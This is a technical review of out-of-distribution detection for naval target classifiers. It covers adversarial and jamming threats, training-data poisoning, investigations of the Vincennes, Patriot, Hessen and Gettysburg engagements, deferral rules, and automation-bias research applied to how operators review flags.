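*TriScore*, from October 2026, tests whether several signals are harder to defeat than one. It combines energy with two other measures. The first estimates how small a change in the features would alter the label. If "missile" leads by 6 and one unit of change can reduce the lead by 3, the label is about two units from changing. If one unit can reduce the lead by 12, the label is about half a unit from changing. The second compares the classifier's answers for an image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy.

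On four large networks, TriScore had a higher average AUROC than any of 15 other methods at recognising images altered to mislead the classifier. Several of the others fell close to chance on at least one network, and different methods failed on different networks. However, the attacks weren't designed to evade the detector. The results therefore support using varied signals against an opponent who doesn't know about the detector, but give little evidence about one who does.

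### Recognising the target and the jamming together

A radar opponent usually cannot edit the numbers inside a ship's computer, but it can use jamming to add energy to the target's echo at the receiver. The mixture still contains information about both the target and the jamming. *JointHRRP-Net* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that separates a range profile into a part dominated by the target and a part dominated by jamming, then identifies the aircraft from the first and the kinds of jamming from the second.

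They tested it on simulated profiles of 12 aircraft, with added noise and one to four kinds of simulated jamming. The network identified 94% of the aircraft correctly, or 89% without the separation step, compared with 86% for the best existing method. It also named the exact combination of jamming in 93% of cases. Under the strongest noise and jamming tested, it identified about 76% of the aircraft and 92% of the combinations. With measured profiles of three aircraft and simulated jamming, accuracy was about 96%.

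Knowing that jamming is present would help a crew interpret a strange profile. An OOD detector might give the same score to a new aircraft and a familiar one under jamming, whereas this network can report a known type and the interference separately. Unlike bad weather, reported jamming is also evidence that somebody is interfering on purpose.

The evidence for rejecting unknown aircraft is weaker. Zhao and colleagues trained the network on nine aircraft, held out the other three, and applied OpenMax. The AUROC was 0.905, and the system accepted 99.75% of known aircraft. If the scores for known and unknown aircraft followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with those results would catch only about 17% of the unknown aircraft. Training and testing also used the same four kinds of jamming, none of which adapted to the network. The results therefore show that a network can learn to recognise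 aircraft despite familiar jamming, but they do not show how it would handle a new kind.

### Corrupted training data as an attack

When a navy retrains its classifier on contacts recorded at sea, some of the training data comes from objects that its opponents control. An opponent might therefore influence the training data without breaking into any computer, although it would not know which records the navy kept or how analysts labelled them. Someone with access to the data ashore could also change the labels.

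Accidental contamination lowered the AUROC only slightly in Bauw and colleagues' micro-Doppler experiment, but this is only a rough guide to the danger because those examples were not chosen to do harm. If an adversary concentrated a similar number of records on one future weapon, the detector could accept that weapon while the average AUROC barely changed. A navy can limit the risk by recording where each example came from, keeping unexplained contacts out of the ordinary data, and comparing each new version with the previous one on contacts whose identity is certain.

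### How far physics, several sensors and secrecy constrain an opponent

Image attacks probably exaggerate what an opponent could do with small changes to a real object. In Stoica and colleagues' tests, the attacker knew the whole network and could alter every pixel independently. A missile's designer cannot set each slice of its range profile separately, and the profile changes as the missile turns. The missile must also carry fuel and a warhead and reach its target, which limits its shape and speed. But the image tests also restrict the attacker to slight changes to a given image, whereas a missile's designer can replace the whole airframe.

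Using several sensors makes the opponent's task harder. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs, and radar, infrared and radio receivers each independently miss 10% of them. Only about one design would escape all three. That design may be impossible to build or useless as a weapon, but if it is practical, an opponent who finds it can use it every time. The sensors' misses may also overlap more than this example assumes, because a design that closely copies a real aircraft could deceive several sensors at once.

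The opponent's limited knowledge is the least durable of these constraints. An opponent normally cannot see a classifier's score or reliably infer it from the ship's response, which also depends on the crew, its rules and the ship's other sensors. But the opponent can observe which attacks fail and change the next ones, as the Houthis did in the Red Sea. Retraining the classifier makes some of what the opponent has learned out of date. If the software leaks, however, the opponent can test designs against a copy without risking any weapons.

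Physical limits deserve the most weight because they remain when secrecy is lost. Nobody has published a test of how much they protect a naval classifier, so neither the image results nor average detection rates from ordinary radar tests can substitute for its miss rate against a deliberate opponent. A navy could measure that miss rate by letting independent testers choose the inputs, within stated limits on what a real object can do and what the opponent knows, and reporting the worst result under each set of limits.

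## Investigations of mistaken engagements

Crews have also fired on undisguised civilian or friendly aircraft. The best-known cases involve the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, US Army Patriot batteries in 2003, the German frigate Hessen in February 2024 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg in December 2024. Official findings are public for all but the Hessen case.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might have flagged the aircraft as unlike its training data. A monitor tracking many contacts might instead have flagged a failing sensor, or neither might have raised an alarm. Investigators can establish what the sensors recorded, what the crew believed and who could have stopped the shot. How a detector would have responded is a matter of judgement, because nobody has published a test of one on the recordings. The response would also depend on the detector's training data, which presumably would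 have covered the area's ordinary air traffic and the hostile types the navy already knew.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters. The ship's radar detected the airliner, an Airbus A300, at 06:47 UTC, 47 nautical miles away. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit it 8 miles away, killing about 290 people.

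Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. It was flying at 383 knots, inside a 20-mile-wide airway and about 3 miles from the centreline. Its transponder responded only in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The head of the analysis said the data were as good as any his analysts had worked with.

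The crew first designated the contact "unidentified assumed hostile". About three minutes after take-off, an operator received a single IFF reply in Mode II, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He announced an F-14, and the crew relabelled the contact as one. The reply probably came from another aircraft, since Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II. The operator had set his equipment to accept replies from around Bandar Abbas, and it stayed set to that area as the airliner moved away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The main radar system held only Mode III for the track.

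When the airliner was within about 15 miles, another operator began reporting that it was descending and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, and the officer who advised him on air threats passed on the reports without checking his own readout. Navy medical specialists suggested that the operator's behaviour might be "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of an attack rejects data that do not fit.

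Several people could have changed the outcome. The adviser could have checked the altitude. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody pursued it. The task force commander, who was elsewhere, agreed to an engagement but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. The captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he held fire when it reached that distance. The airliner never answered the warnings, and investigators noted that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

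The inquiry concluded that the captain's decision was correct given the information he had. Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that the last false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely. He also thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the captain had to treat an unidentified contact as a possible attacker. Crist's view of the descent report seems more plausible, since a diving aircraft looks far more like an attacker than a climbing one. But if Crowe was right about the label, a detector that changed "F-14" back to "unknown" would not have saved the airliner.

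An OOD detector would probably not have flagged the flight. Airbuses normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots, so 383 knots was only slightly fast. The flight had left 27 minutes late and was a little off the centre of its airway, but neither was strange in a region where at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in a week. Checking its speed against the F-14 label would not have helped either, because Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots. A sensor monitor would have found little, since the radar was working well.

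Simpler software, with no learned model, might have helped more. It could have compared the distance of the Mode II reply with that of the airliner. It could also have shown whether a contact was ascending or descending, a display that Crowe recommended considering.

The first official account of the flight was wrong in ways that would change the result of a detector test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said that the aircraft was flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its normal corridor. An engineer who tested a detector on that flight path might well get a flag, and might wrongly conclude that the detector would have prevented the shot.

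### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In 2003 US Army Patriot batteries shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries were on land, but software played a larger part in labelling the aircraft than it had aboard Vincennes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that one aircraft was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the other for a ballistic missile.

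The Tornado case is better documented. Accounts date it to either 22 or 23 March. The Register (2004) quotes the British accident summary, which gives the time as 23:48 Zulu on 22 March, or 02:48 local time on the 23rd. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it was descending rapidly from 23,000 feet, about 16 miles from the battery, when the missile hit. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that its IFF equipment had probably lost power, although it seemed normal to the crew.

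According to a British minister's summary of the RAF inquiry (Hansard, 2004), the immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and fired in self-defence. Contributing factors included the failed IFF, the broad criteria programmed into Patriot for recognising such missiles, and rules of engagement that gave friendly aircraft too little protection. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* adds crew training, firing doctrine and the battery's isolation. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

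The news report says that the criteria were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available. Covering many types reduces the chance of missing one but makes false matches more likely. Suppose the criteria for one type match 1 in 10,000 friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the war, so those criteria would match about four of them. Criteria that covered ten types, each matching different flights, would match about 41. The crews would depend on IFF to identify all 41 as friendly, and the Defense Science Board found that the IFF mode meant for this purpose "performed very poorly".

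DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British inquiry questioned the rules themselves, which is compatible with the American finding because a crew can correctly follow a bad procedure.

A detector trained on ordinary coalition traffic would probably not have flagged the Tornado, since aircraft descend towards their bases every day. Its designers might instead have trained it only on missiles, because Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in that war. The Tornado might then have looked very unfamiliar, but so would thousands of other friendly flights, and crews could not have investigated every flag. The F/A-18 is harder to judge because the Defense Science Board's public summary does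 not explain the error. A fighter should not move like a ballistic missile, so the track itself may have been wrong.

A missing IFF reply from one aircraft would not have revealed a fault, because an enemy missile does not reply either. Poor IFF performance across many aircraft could reveal one, and the Army knew about this pattern before the war. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing, according to which past exercises had shown too few positive identifications and "too many points of failure". The Defense Science Board said it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix.

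The Defense Science Board also criticised how crews operated the system. Their training had taught them to trust largely automatic software designed for heavy missile attacks, but the war brought only nine ballistic-missile engagements among those 41,000 friendly sorties, a case of label shift. The board recommended giving operators more control.

### The German frigate Hessen

In late February 2024 the crew of the frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a drone over the Red Sea. Both missed, and the drone turned out to be American. German officials said the crew could not identify it and that allied forces had not recognised it as theirs when asked. No public inquiry gives the drone's speed, height, IFF status or label in the ship's combat system, so this case supports fewer conclusions than the others.

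Press reports identified the drone as an MQ-9 Reaper, a large propeller-driven type in service since 2007. A classifier trained on common military drones could have correctly labelled it "drone" and raised no flag. The crew needed to know whose drone it was, which a drone's shape and movement do not reveal. A detector trained without such drones might have flagged it as unfamiliar, but the crew already knew they had not identified it. Better information about allied flights would have helped them more than a flag.

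### USS Gettysburg

Gettysburg was escorting the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when its crew fired on two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets. One missile destroyed a jet after its two aviators had ejected, and the other passed just behind the second jet. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The Navy released its report a year later with many passages removed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group as causes. Most of the public detail comes from journalists who read the 152-page report.

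Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) places the shots between 23:25 and 23:26 Zulu on 21 December. Yemen is three hours ahead of Zulu, so it was 02:25 there on 22 December, the date in the Navy's summary. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the time as "shortly before 2 a.m. local time". That could be a loose estimate, or the ships may have kept their clocks two hours ahead of Zulu, which would make it 01:25.

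Two jets were returning to the carrier after US strikes on Yemen when the crew of Gettysburg mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The Houthis had retaliated sooner than the crew expected, and the ships had already shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Observers aboard Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The system showed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", Air Force Times reports.

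Several sources of evidence had failed or weakened that night. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down repeatedly. IFF sometimes displayed old replies, failed to display replies in its newest secure mode or failed to match them with other tracking data. A helicopter was landing on Gettysburg, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. According to The War Zone, the people on watch did not know that IFF was not working.

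They did not know about the fault, and this affected how they interpreted silence from a contact. Suppose working equipment gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and never from a missile. Silence is then 50 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If faulty equipment gets a reply from only half of friendly aircraft, silence is just twice as likely from a missile. With prior odds of 1 to 20 that a contact is a missile, silence raises the probability to 71% if the equipment works but only 9% if it is faulty, so a crew unaware of the fault could be far too confident that a silent contact is a missile.

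At about the time of the shots, a lawyer on the strike group's staff saw friendly symbols on what the ship had called a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the staff's battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. The investigators concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the engagement, and that the ship's captain had made the wrong decision given all the information available to him. They also found that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*.

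A detector of unfamiliar contacts would probably have missed the problem, because Super Hornets returning to a carrier are among the most familiar contacts that an escort ship meets. The reduced radar coverage may have made the jets harder to identify by shortening their track histories. A jet that first appears at close range can resemble a missile that has just crossed the radar horizon, so a classifier might have labelled the jets as missiles with high confidence.

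A sensor monitor had a better chance of detecting the fault. Suppose ten of the carrier's aircraft are airborne and each normally has a 2% chance of failing to answer an IFF query. If the failures are independent, four or more would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100,000, so they would be strong evidence of a fault. However, the monitor would need a way other than IFF to identify friendly aircraft, and Link 16, the obvious source, was also unreliable.

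Counting replies would not reveal old replies that still appeared on the screen. A jet flying at 130 metres per second moves 1.3 km in ten seconds, so the monitor would also have to compare the position of each reply with the radar track. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem was not confined to Gettysburg, so if engineers had set the monitor's threshold with recordings from other affected ships, it might have classed the fault as normal.

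As with Vincennes, a simulation based on the first official account would misrepresent the contact. Central Command said the jet had just flown off the carrier (Fortune, 2024), but it was actually approaching the ships to land.

### When the contact is already unknown

The table separates the facts from the judgement about a flag.

| Case | Established: actual contact and its label | Established: main problem with the evidence | Judgement: contact flag | Judgement: sensor flag |
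|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Airliner labelled "F-14" | Misattributed IFF reply and false reports of descent | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Patriot (Tornado) | Friendly jet classified as an anti-radiation missile | Failed transponder, wide criteria and an isolated battery | Unlikely with normal traffic in the training data | Unlikely from one silent aircraft |
| Hessen | US drone treated as unidentified | Allies did not recognise it | Uncertain | Uncertain |
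| Gettysburg | Friendly jets taken for cruise missiles | IFF and data-link faults and reduced radar coverage | Unlikely | Plausible with independent data on friendly aircraft |

The Tornado and the Super Hornets were familiar aircraft, but the crews viewed them through degraded equipment. Iran Air 655 was also a familiar aircraft, and the radar showed it clearly, but the crew acted on false reports. None of the cases clearly involves a type of aircraft that the defenders had never encountered, which is the situation most OOD detectors address.

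Aboard three of the ships, the contact was also "unknown" or unidentified at some point before the crew fired. An OOD flag would have repeated this information without indicating how to respond. A flag might lead a crew to look again in peacetime, but during an attack they might take it as a sign of a new enemy weapon and fire sooner. Its effect therefore depends on the rule attached to it, such as a requirement to check the altitude or contact the carrier before firing.

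A crew could take the message "unfamiliar contact" as a reason either to hold fire or to shoot. A more specific message, such as "IFF has failed on several friendly aircraft", would be harder to misread because it gives the crew a reason to doubt the evidence against a contact. Even that message might not have worked aboard Gettysburg, where sailors had seen frequent IFF problems for weeks and information about the faults had not moved properly up the chain of command.

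### What investigations leave out

Navies investigate mistaken shots far more thoroughly than correct decisions. There would be no wreckage and probably no public report if a detector flagged a strange contact and the crew correctly held fire, or if a crew recognised a new weapon in time. The War Zone's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New In Modern Air Warfare* collects many mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, but a list of mistakes cannot show how often crews avoided them.

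This selection can also hide which situations are most dangerous. Suppose crews meet familiar friendly aircraft under degraded sensing 1,000 times and make a serious mistake 4 times, or 0.4%. They meet new kinds of weapon 20 times and make one serious mistake, or 5%. Investigators who examine every mistake will see four cases involving familiar aircraft and only one involving a new weapon, even though a serious mistake was more than 12 times as likely in each encounter with a new weapon. The frequency of familiar aircraft in these investigations is therefore not evidence that new weapons are easier to handle.

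A few averted shots and lesser errors reach the public record. The Register quotes a witness who described a representative of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, running in and shouting "Don't shoot!" The Vincennes inquiry includes an incident from June 1988, when the crew of USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing in Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. No missile was involved, so few people outside the region would have heard of it without the later disaster.

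The inquiry also reports the US task force's count of challenges issued by ships in the Gulf. In the month before the shootdown, ships issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. This count is more informative than a list of accidents, but it covers only contacts that had already worried a crew. Airliners made up 1.3% of challenged contacts but a much larger share of all air traffic, so a detector trained only on challenged contacts would have underestimated how common airliners were.

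These cases are evidence about failed sensors, faulty rules and human decisions, all of which would also affect a learned classifier. None of them establishes that a learned classifier failed. Crowe wrote that Aegis in 1988 "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". Patriot's missile criteria were programmed rules, although a report on the Tornado case now appears in a database of AI incidents. Public accounts of the Hessen and Gettysburg cases do not identify any machine-learning component that chose the label.

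Recordings could better test whether a detector would have helped prevent a mistaken engagement. The Vincennes tapes recorded the position, movement and IFF replies of every contact the ship's system held, second by second. With similar recordings from modern ships, a navy could replay a mistaken engagement through a detector whose threshold was already fixed, then compare the target's score with those of ordinary aircraft nearby. If the detector flagged the target but also flagged one in five airliners, a crew would have had little reason to heed it. The replay should also include a random sample of encounters that ended without a shot, since this is the only way to measure how often the detector would have interfered with a correct decision not to fire.

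## Human review of flagged contacts

A flag helps only if someone has time to act on it. With a radar antenna 25 metres above the water and a missile flying at 5 metres, the radar horizon is 4.1 × (√25 + √5), or about 30 km. At 680 metres per second, twice the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in 44 seconds, and other steps take up most of that time. The times in the table are illustrative and assume that the crew wants to hit the target at least 5 km from the ship, with an interceptor that averages 800 metres per second. They also assume that the drone flies at 50 metres per second and that the radar first detects it at 15 km.

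| Step | Supersonic missile | Slow drone |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the target reaches the ship | 44 s | 300 s |
| Detecting it and forming a firm track | 8 s | 8 s |
| Classification and threat evaluation | 2 s | 2 s |
| Assigning and launching an interceptor | 6 s | 6 s |
| Interceptor's flight to 5 km | 6 s | 6 s |
| Target's last 5 km | 7 s | 100 s |
| Left for human review | 15 s | 178 s |

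In those 15 seconds, someone has to notice the flag, look at the evidence, decide, and tell the person who fires. Liebhaber and Feher's participants typically used 6 to 13 cues to judge an aircraft, which would leave one to two and a half seconds for each. If the crew reserves 12 seconds for a second shot in case the first misses, only 3 seconds remain.

With the drone, the crew has about three minutes, enough to point a camera at it, call it by radio or ask another ship. Real encounters may allow much less time, such as the 30 to 90 seconds in NAVAIR's request for drone-recognition software, so a navy can't sensibly use one review procedure for every flag. For the fastest threats, the commander has to make most of the decision beforehand by settling which responses the crew or the system may use and under what conditions.

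### When a classifier should defer

Passing a case to a human instead of acting on the classifier's answer is called deferral. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a classifier that is allowed to decline. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a deferral costs d. If the classifier's preferred type has probability p, acting on it costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should defer when

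p < 1 − d

The classifier defers to a human reviewer when its highest probability is below 1 − d, where d is the penalty for deferring. With d at 0.1, it defers whenever that probability is below 90%. The penalty has to account for the reviewer's time and mistakes. If d is 0.75 or more, a classifier with four types should never defer, because its highest probability cannot fall below 25%.

Chow's rule is reliable only when the classifier's probabilities are correct, and distribution shift can make them wrong. The rule also flags only contacts that resemble several known types. A ship therefore needs a separate score for how unfamiliar each contact is, so that a human also reviews unfamiliar contacts that the classifier labels with high confidence.

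Engineers often describe deferral with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of contacts the classifier does not defer, and risk is its error rate on those contacts. Suppose a classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 contacts, a risk of 5% at full coverage. If it defers the 100 contacts it is least sure of, including 30 of the errors, coverage falls to 90% and risk to 20 ÷ 900, or 2.2%. Deferring another 100 that include 10 more errors reduces the risk to 1.25%.

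The curve doesn't show what happens to the deferred contacts. In the first step, the classifier would have been wrong about 30 of the 100 deferred contacts. A reviewer who gets 20 of them wrong reduces the total number of errors from 50 to 40, but one who gets 35 wrong raises it to 55. Deferral reduces errors only if the reviewer does better than the classifier on those contacts, and people may also struggle with contacts that are hard for software.

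"Learning to defer" methods take the human reviewer's accuracy into account. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) trained a model to allow for the strengths and weaknesses of the person who reviews its deferred cases. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed a training penalty that leads towards the best deferral rule given enough data. If all errors are equally serious and review has no downside, that rule is to defer whenever the human is more likely to be right than the classifier. The classifier should therefore keep a contact on which it is 70% reliable and the operator 60%, but defer one on which it is 85% reliable and an operator with a radio is 97% reliable, even though it is more confident about the second contact.

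To learn such a rule, engineers need records of operators' decisions on many contacts, along with the correct answers, and they have none for a new weapon. An operator's accuracy can also change with fatigue, workload and the time available, so a rule learned from calm exercises may refer too many contacts to a crew under attack.

### When waiting is the expensive choice

Deferral can be dangerous because nobody fires during the review, and if the contact is a missile, it keeps approaching. Suppose that failing to stop a missile and firing at a harmless aircraft each count as a loss of 100 units. One interceptor stops a missile 80% of the time, and two fired in turn stop it 96% of the time. A review leaves time for only one shot, and the reviewer makes the right decision 90% of the time.

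Firing immediately at a missile gives an average loss of 4 units, because 4% of missiles get through both shots. Reviewing the missile first raises the average loss to 28 units. The reviewer wrongly holds fire in one case in ten, which adds 10 units, and a single interceptor fails 20% of the time in the other nine, which adds 18. Reviewing a harmless aircraft gives an average loss of 10 units, because the reviewer wrongly fires at one in ten. The table combines these figures for three probabilities that the contact is a missile.

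| Probability of a missile | Fire now | Hold fire | Review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98 | 2 | 10 |
| 50% | 52 | 50 | 19 |
| 95% | 9 | 95 | 27 |

Human review has the lowest expected loss when the probability that a contact is hostile is between about 12% and 79%. For a slow drone, where review still leaves the crew time for a second shot, the range widens to between 10% and 90%. If a missile is so fast that the crew would lose its only chance to fire during the review, review is never better than holding fire immediately.

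The result also depends on how harmful each error is. If firing at a harmless aircraft is ten times as bad as failing to stop a missile, review is the best option when the probability that the contact is a missile is between 58% and 97%. Below 58%, holding fire is better, because even a reviewer who is right 90% of the time would wrongly order too many shots.

This calculation is difficult to apply to a contact that a detector has flagged as unfamiliar, because it requires the probability that the contact is a missile, and the classifier's estimate of that probability is unreliable. A crew would have to estimate the probability themselves from the declared threat level, intelligence and the contact's behaviour.

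### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer contributes most by adding evidence that the classifier did not have. Suppose the classifier gives a contact a 50% probability of being hostile. An officer orders it by radio to turn away, and it does. If a harmless aircraft is 50 times as likely as an attacker to obey, the probability that the contact is hostile falls to 1 in 51, or about 2%. Looking again at the range profile the classifier used would barely change the probability, unless the officer can recognise something in the profile that the software missed.

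A second look at the same evidence can do harm if that evidence is counted twice. Suppose a missile is ten times as likely as an airliner to produce the observed profile. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of a missile is now 91%. If the officer reads the same profile, reaches the same view and treats it as independent confirmation, the odds rise to 100 to 1 and the probability to 99%, without any new evidence.

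The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers part of this problem. A project whose AI advises an operator should identify the operator's other sources of information and where they come from. The stated purpose is to understand how strongly the AI may influence the decision. If the other sources show data from the same radar the AI uses, the operator's review is much less independent than it appears.

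### Experiments with operators

In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) asked 27 experienced US Navy users to watch a crowded airspace and respond to threats in a simulated naval air-defence task. Software continuously rated the aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Users' response times to threatening aircraft were 25% better than with an ordinary display, and 25 of the 27 preferred the dimming. They also checked some of the dimmed aircraft, and the software had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be threats.

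These users had the evidence they needed to check the software and used it, but people do not always do so. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flight task that required them to respond to events shown on gauges. Some also had a highly but not perfectly reliable aid that announced the events. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Some students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that the gauges contradicted, although they knew the gauges were always right.

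This tendency to rely on an aid instead of one's own checks is called automation bias. For a ship, missed announcements are the more worrying failure. A crew that grows used to a detector may look less carefully at contacts it has not flagged, including a new weapon that the detector classifies as familiar. The crew could then be less likely to notice the weapon than if they had no detector. The naval users may have avoided this bias because of their experience, or because dimmed symbols remained visible and easy to check. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which mattered more.

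An aid's mistakes can do more harm when the aid is more reliable. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had participants match enemy targets with friendly artillery under time pressure, using an aid that was right in either 60% or 80% of cases. Correct advice made decisions faster. With the 80% aid, wrong recommendations about what to do lowered accuracy more than wrong help with organising the information did. This favours a ship's display that shows the evidence behind a flag over one that simply recommends "hold" or "fire".

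Rare targets are a problem for people as well as software. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked observers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. The observers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. They were not sailors defending a ship, but a reviewer who has dismissed several hundred false alarms, which the earlier arithmetic implies could happen within a day, might well dismiss the next flag more quickly.

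In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied an aid for soldiers that answered either "friend" or "unknown". Like an OOD flag, the "unknown" reply was ambiguous, because it could mean an enemy or a friend the aid had failed to recognise. Participants relied on the reply more appropriately when the researchers told them how often it was right. At sea, however, nobody could give a crew an accurate figure for a new weapon, and a figure measured in peacetime would be wrong in war.

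In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), thirty pilots flew a simulator in icing conditions with an aid that diagnosed where ice was forming. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence update during the flight stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response than those who knew only its overall reliability. This benefit depends on the confidence being informative. If a classifier gives an unfamiliar missile a 99% probability of being an airliner, showing that number prominently could make the crew more likely to misidentify it too.

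Experience with AI also affects how much people trust its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm somewhat. Those with a little more knowledge were prone to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. A short introduction to a new detector might therefore leave sailors more trusting than they should be. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the size of any such effect in a trained crew is uncertain.

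None of these experiments tested an OOD flag with a warship's crew. Their results support giving the crew separate evidence and an accurate account of the aid's limits, but they cannot be used to predict how many new weapons a crew would recognise.

### What a flag should tell the operator

A flag should show its likely cause, because a new weapon, a faulty receiver and a disagreement between two sensors each require a different check.

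| Message | Measurements to show | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar type | The features that do not fit, their usual range and the closest known types | Look with a different kind of sensor |
| Degraded sensor | The share of recent contacts affected and when the change began | Stop relying on that sensor and check earlier labels that depended on it |
| Conflicting evidence | Each sensor's reading, its age and its source | Check that the readings belong to the same object |

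If the classifier labels a contact flying at 240 knots and 300 feet as a helicopter, a useful flag would show that helicopters in the training data flew no faster than 170 knots, that the echo contains no trace of rotor blades, and that the speed comes from the last five radar looks. The operator can check each of these. A strangeness score of 14.2 would not help an operator who has 15 seconds to decide and doesn't know what a normal score is.

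The software will sometimes give the wrong reason for flagging a contact. A confident but wrong diagnosis such as "sensor fault" could lead a crew to ignore a real weapon. The display should therefore give the cause as undetermined when the tests that distinguish an unfamiliar object from a failing sensor disagree or have too little data.

Messages about the sensors also need to include the distance and time of each IFF reply. These details might have made the IFF problems aboard Vincennes and Gettysburg easier to notice.

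The flag should also show how long the crew has left to decide and what the system will do if nobody responds. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires more generally that an interface be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by indicating which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status.

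### Which flag comes first, and what happens without an answer

It is safer to rank flagged contacts by the time left for a decision and the harm a mistake could cause, and to use strangeness only to separate contacts that are otherwise similar. The strangest contact is not always the most urgent. For example, a drifting balloon ten minutes away may have a much higher strangeness score than a new missile that resembles an old one.

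Ranking the contacts well does not give reviewers more time. If each review takes 15 seconds, one person can review 11 of the slow drones in the first table before the 178 seconds run out. If 20 arrive together, that person will not reach the other nine in time. One person can review only the first supersonic missile in a group. An opponent could exploit this by launching cheap, odd-looking decoys ahead of the real attack. More reviewers would help, provided they do not all need the same camera or radio channel.

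Software can reduce the number of flags by combining those with a common cause. If a receiver fault makes 40 aircraft look strange, the crew needs only one message about the receiver. But the software should keep checking each contact, because a missile might arrive during the fault and the software would otherwise group it with the aircraft.

The system can make some responses without waiting for the operator's answer, because they use few resources and are easy to reverse. It can give the contact a longer radar look, repeat the IFF query and point an infrared camera at it while the operator is still reading the message, though each extra look takes radar time from other contacts.

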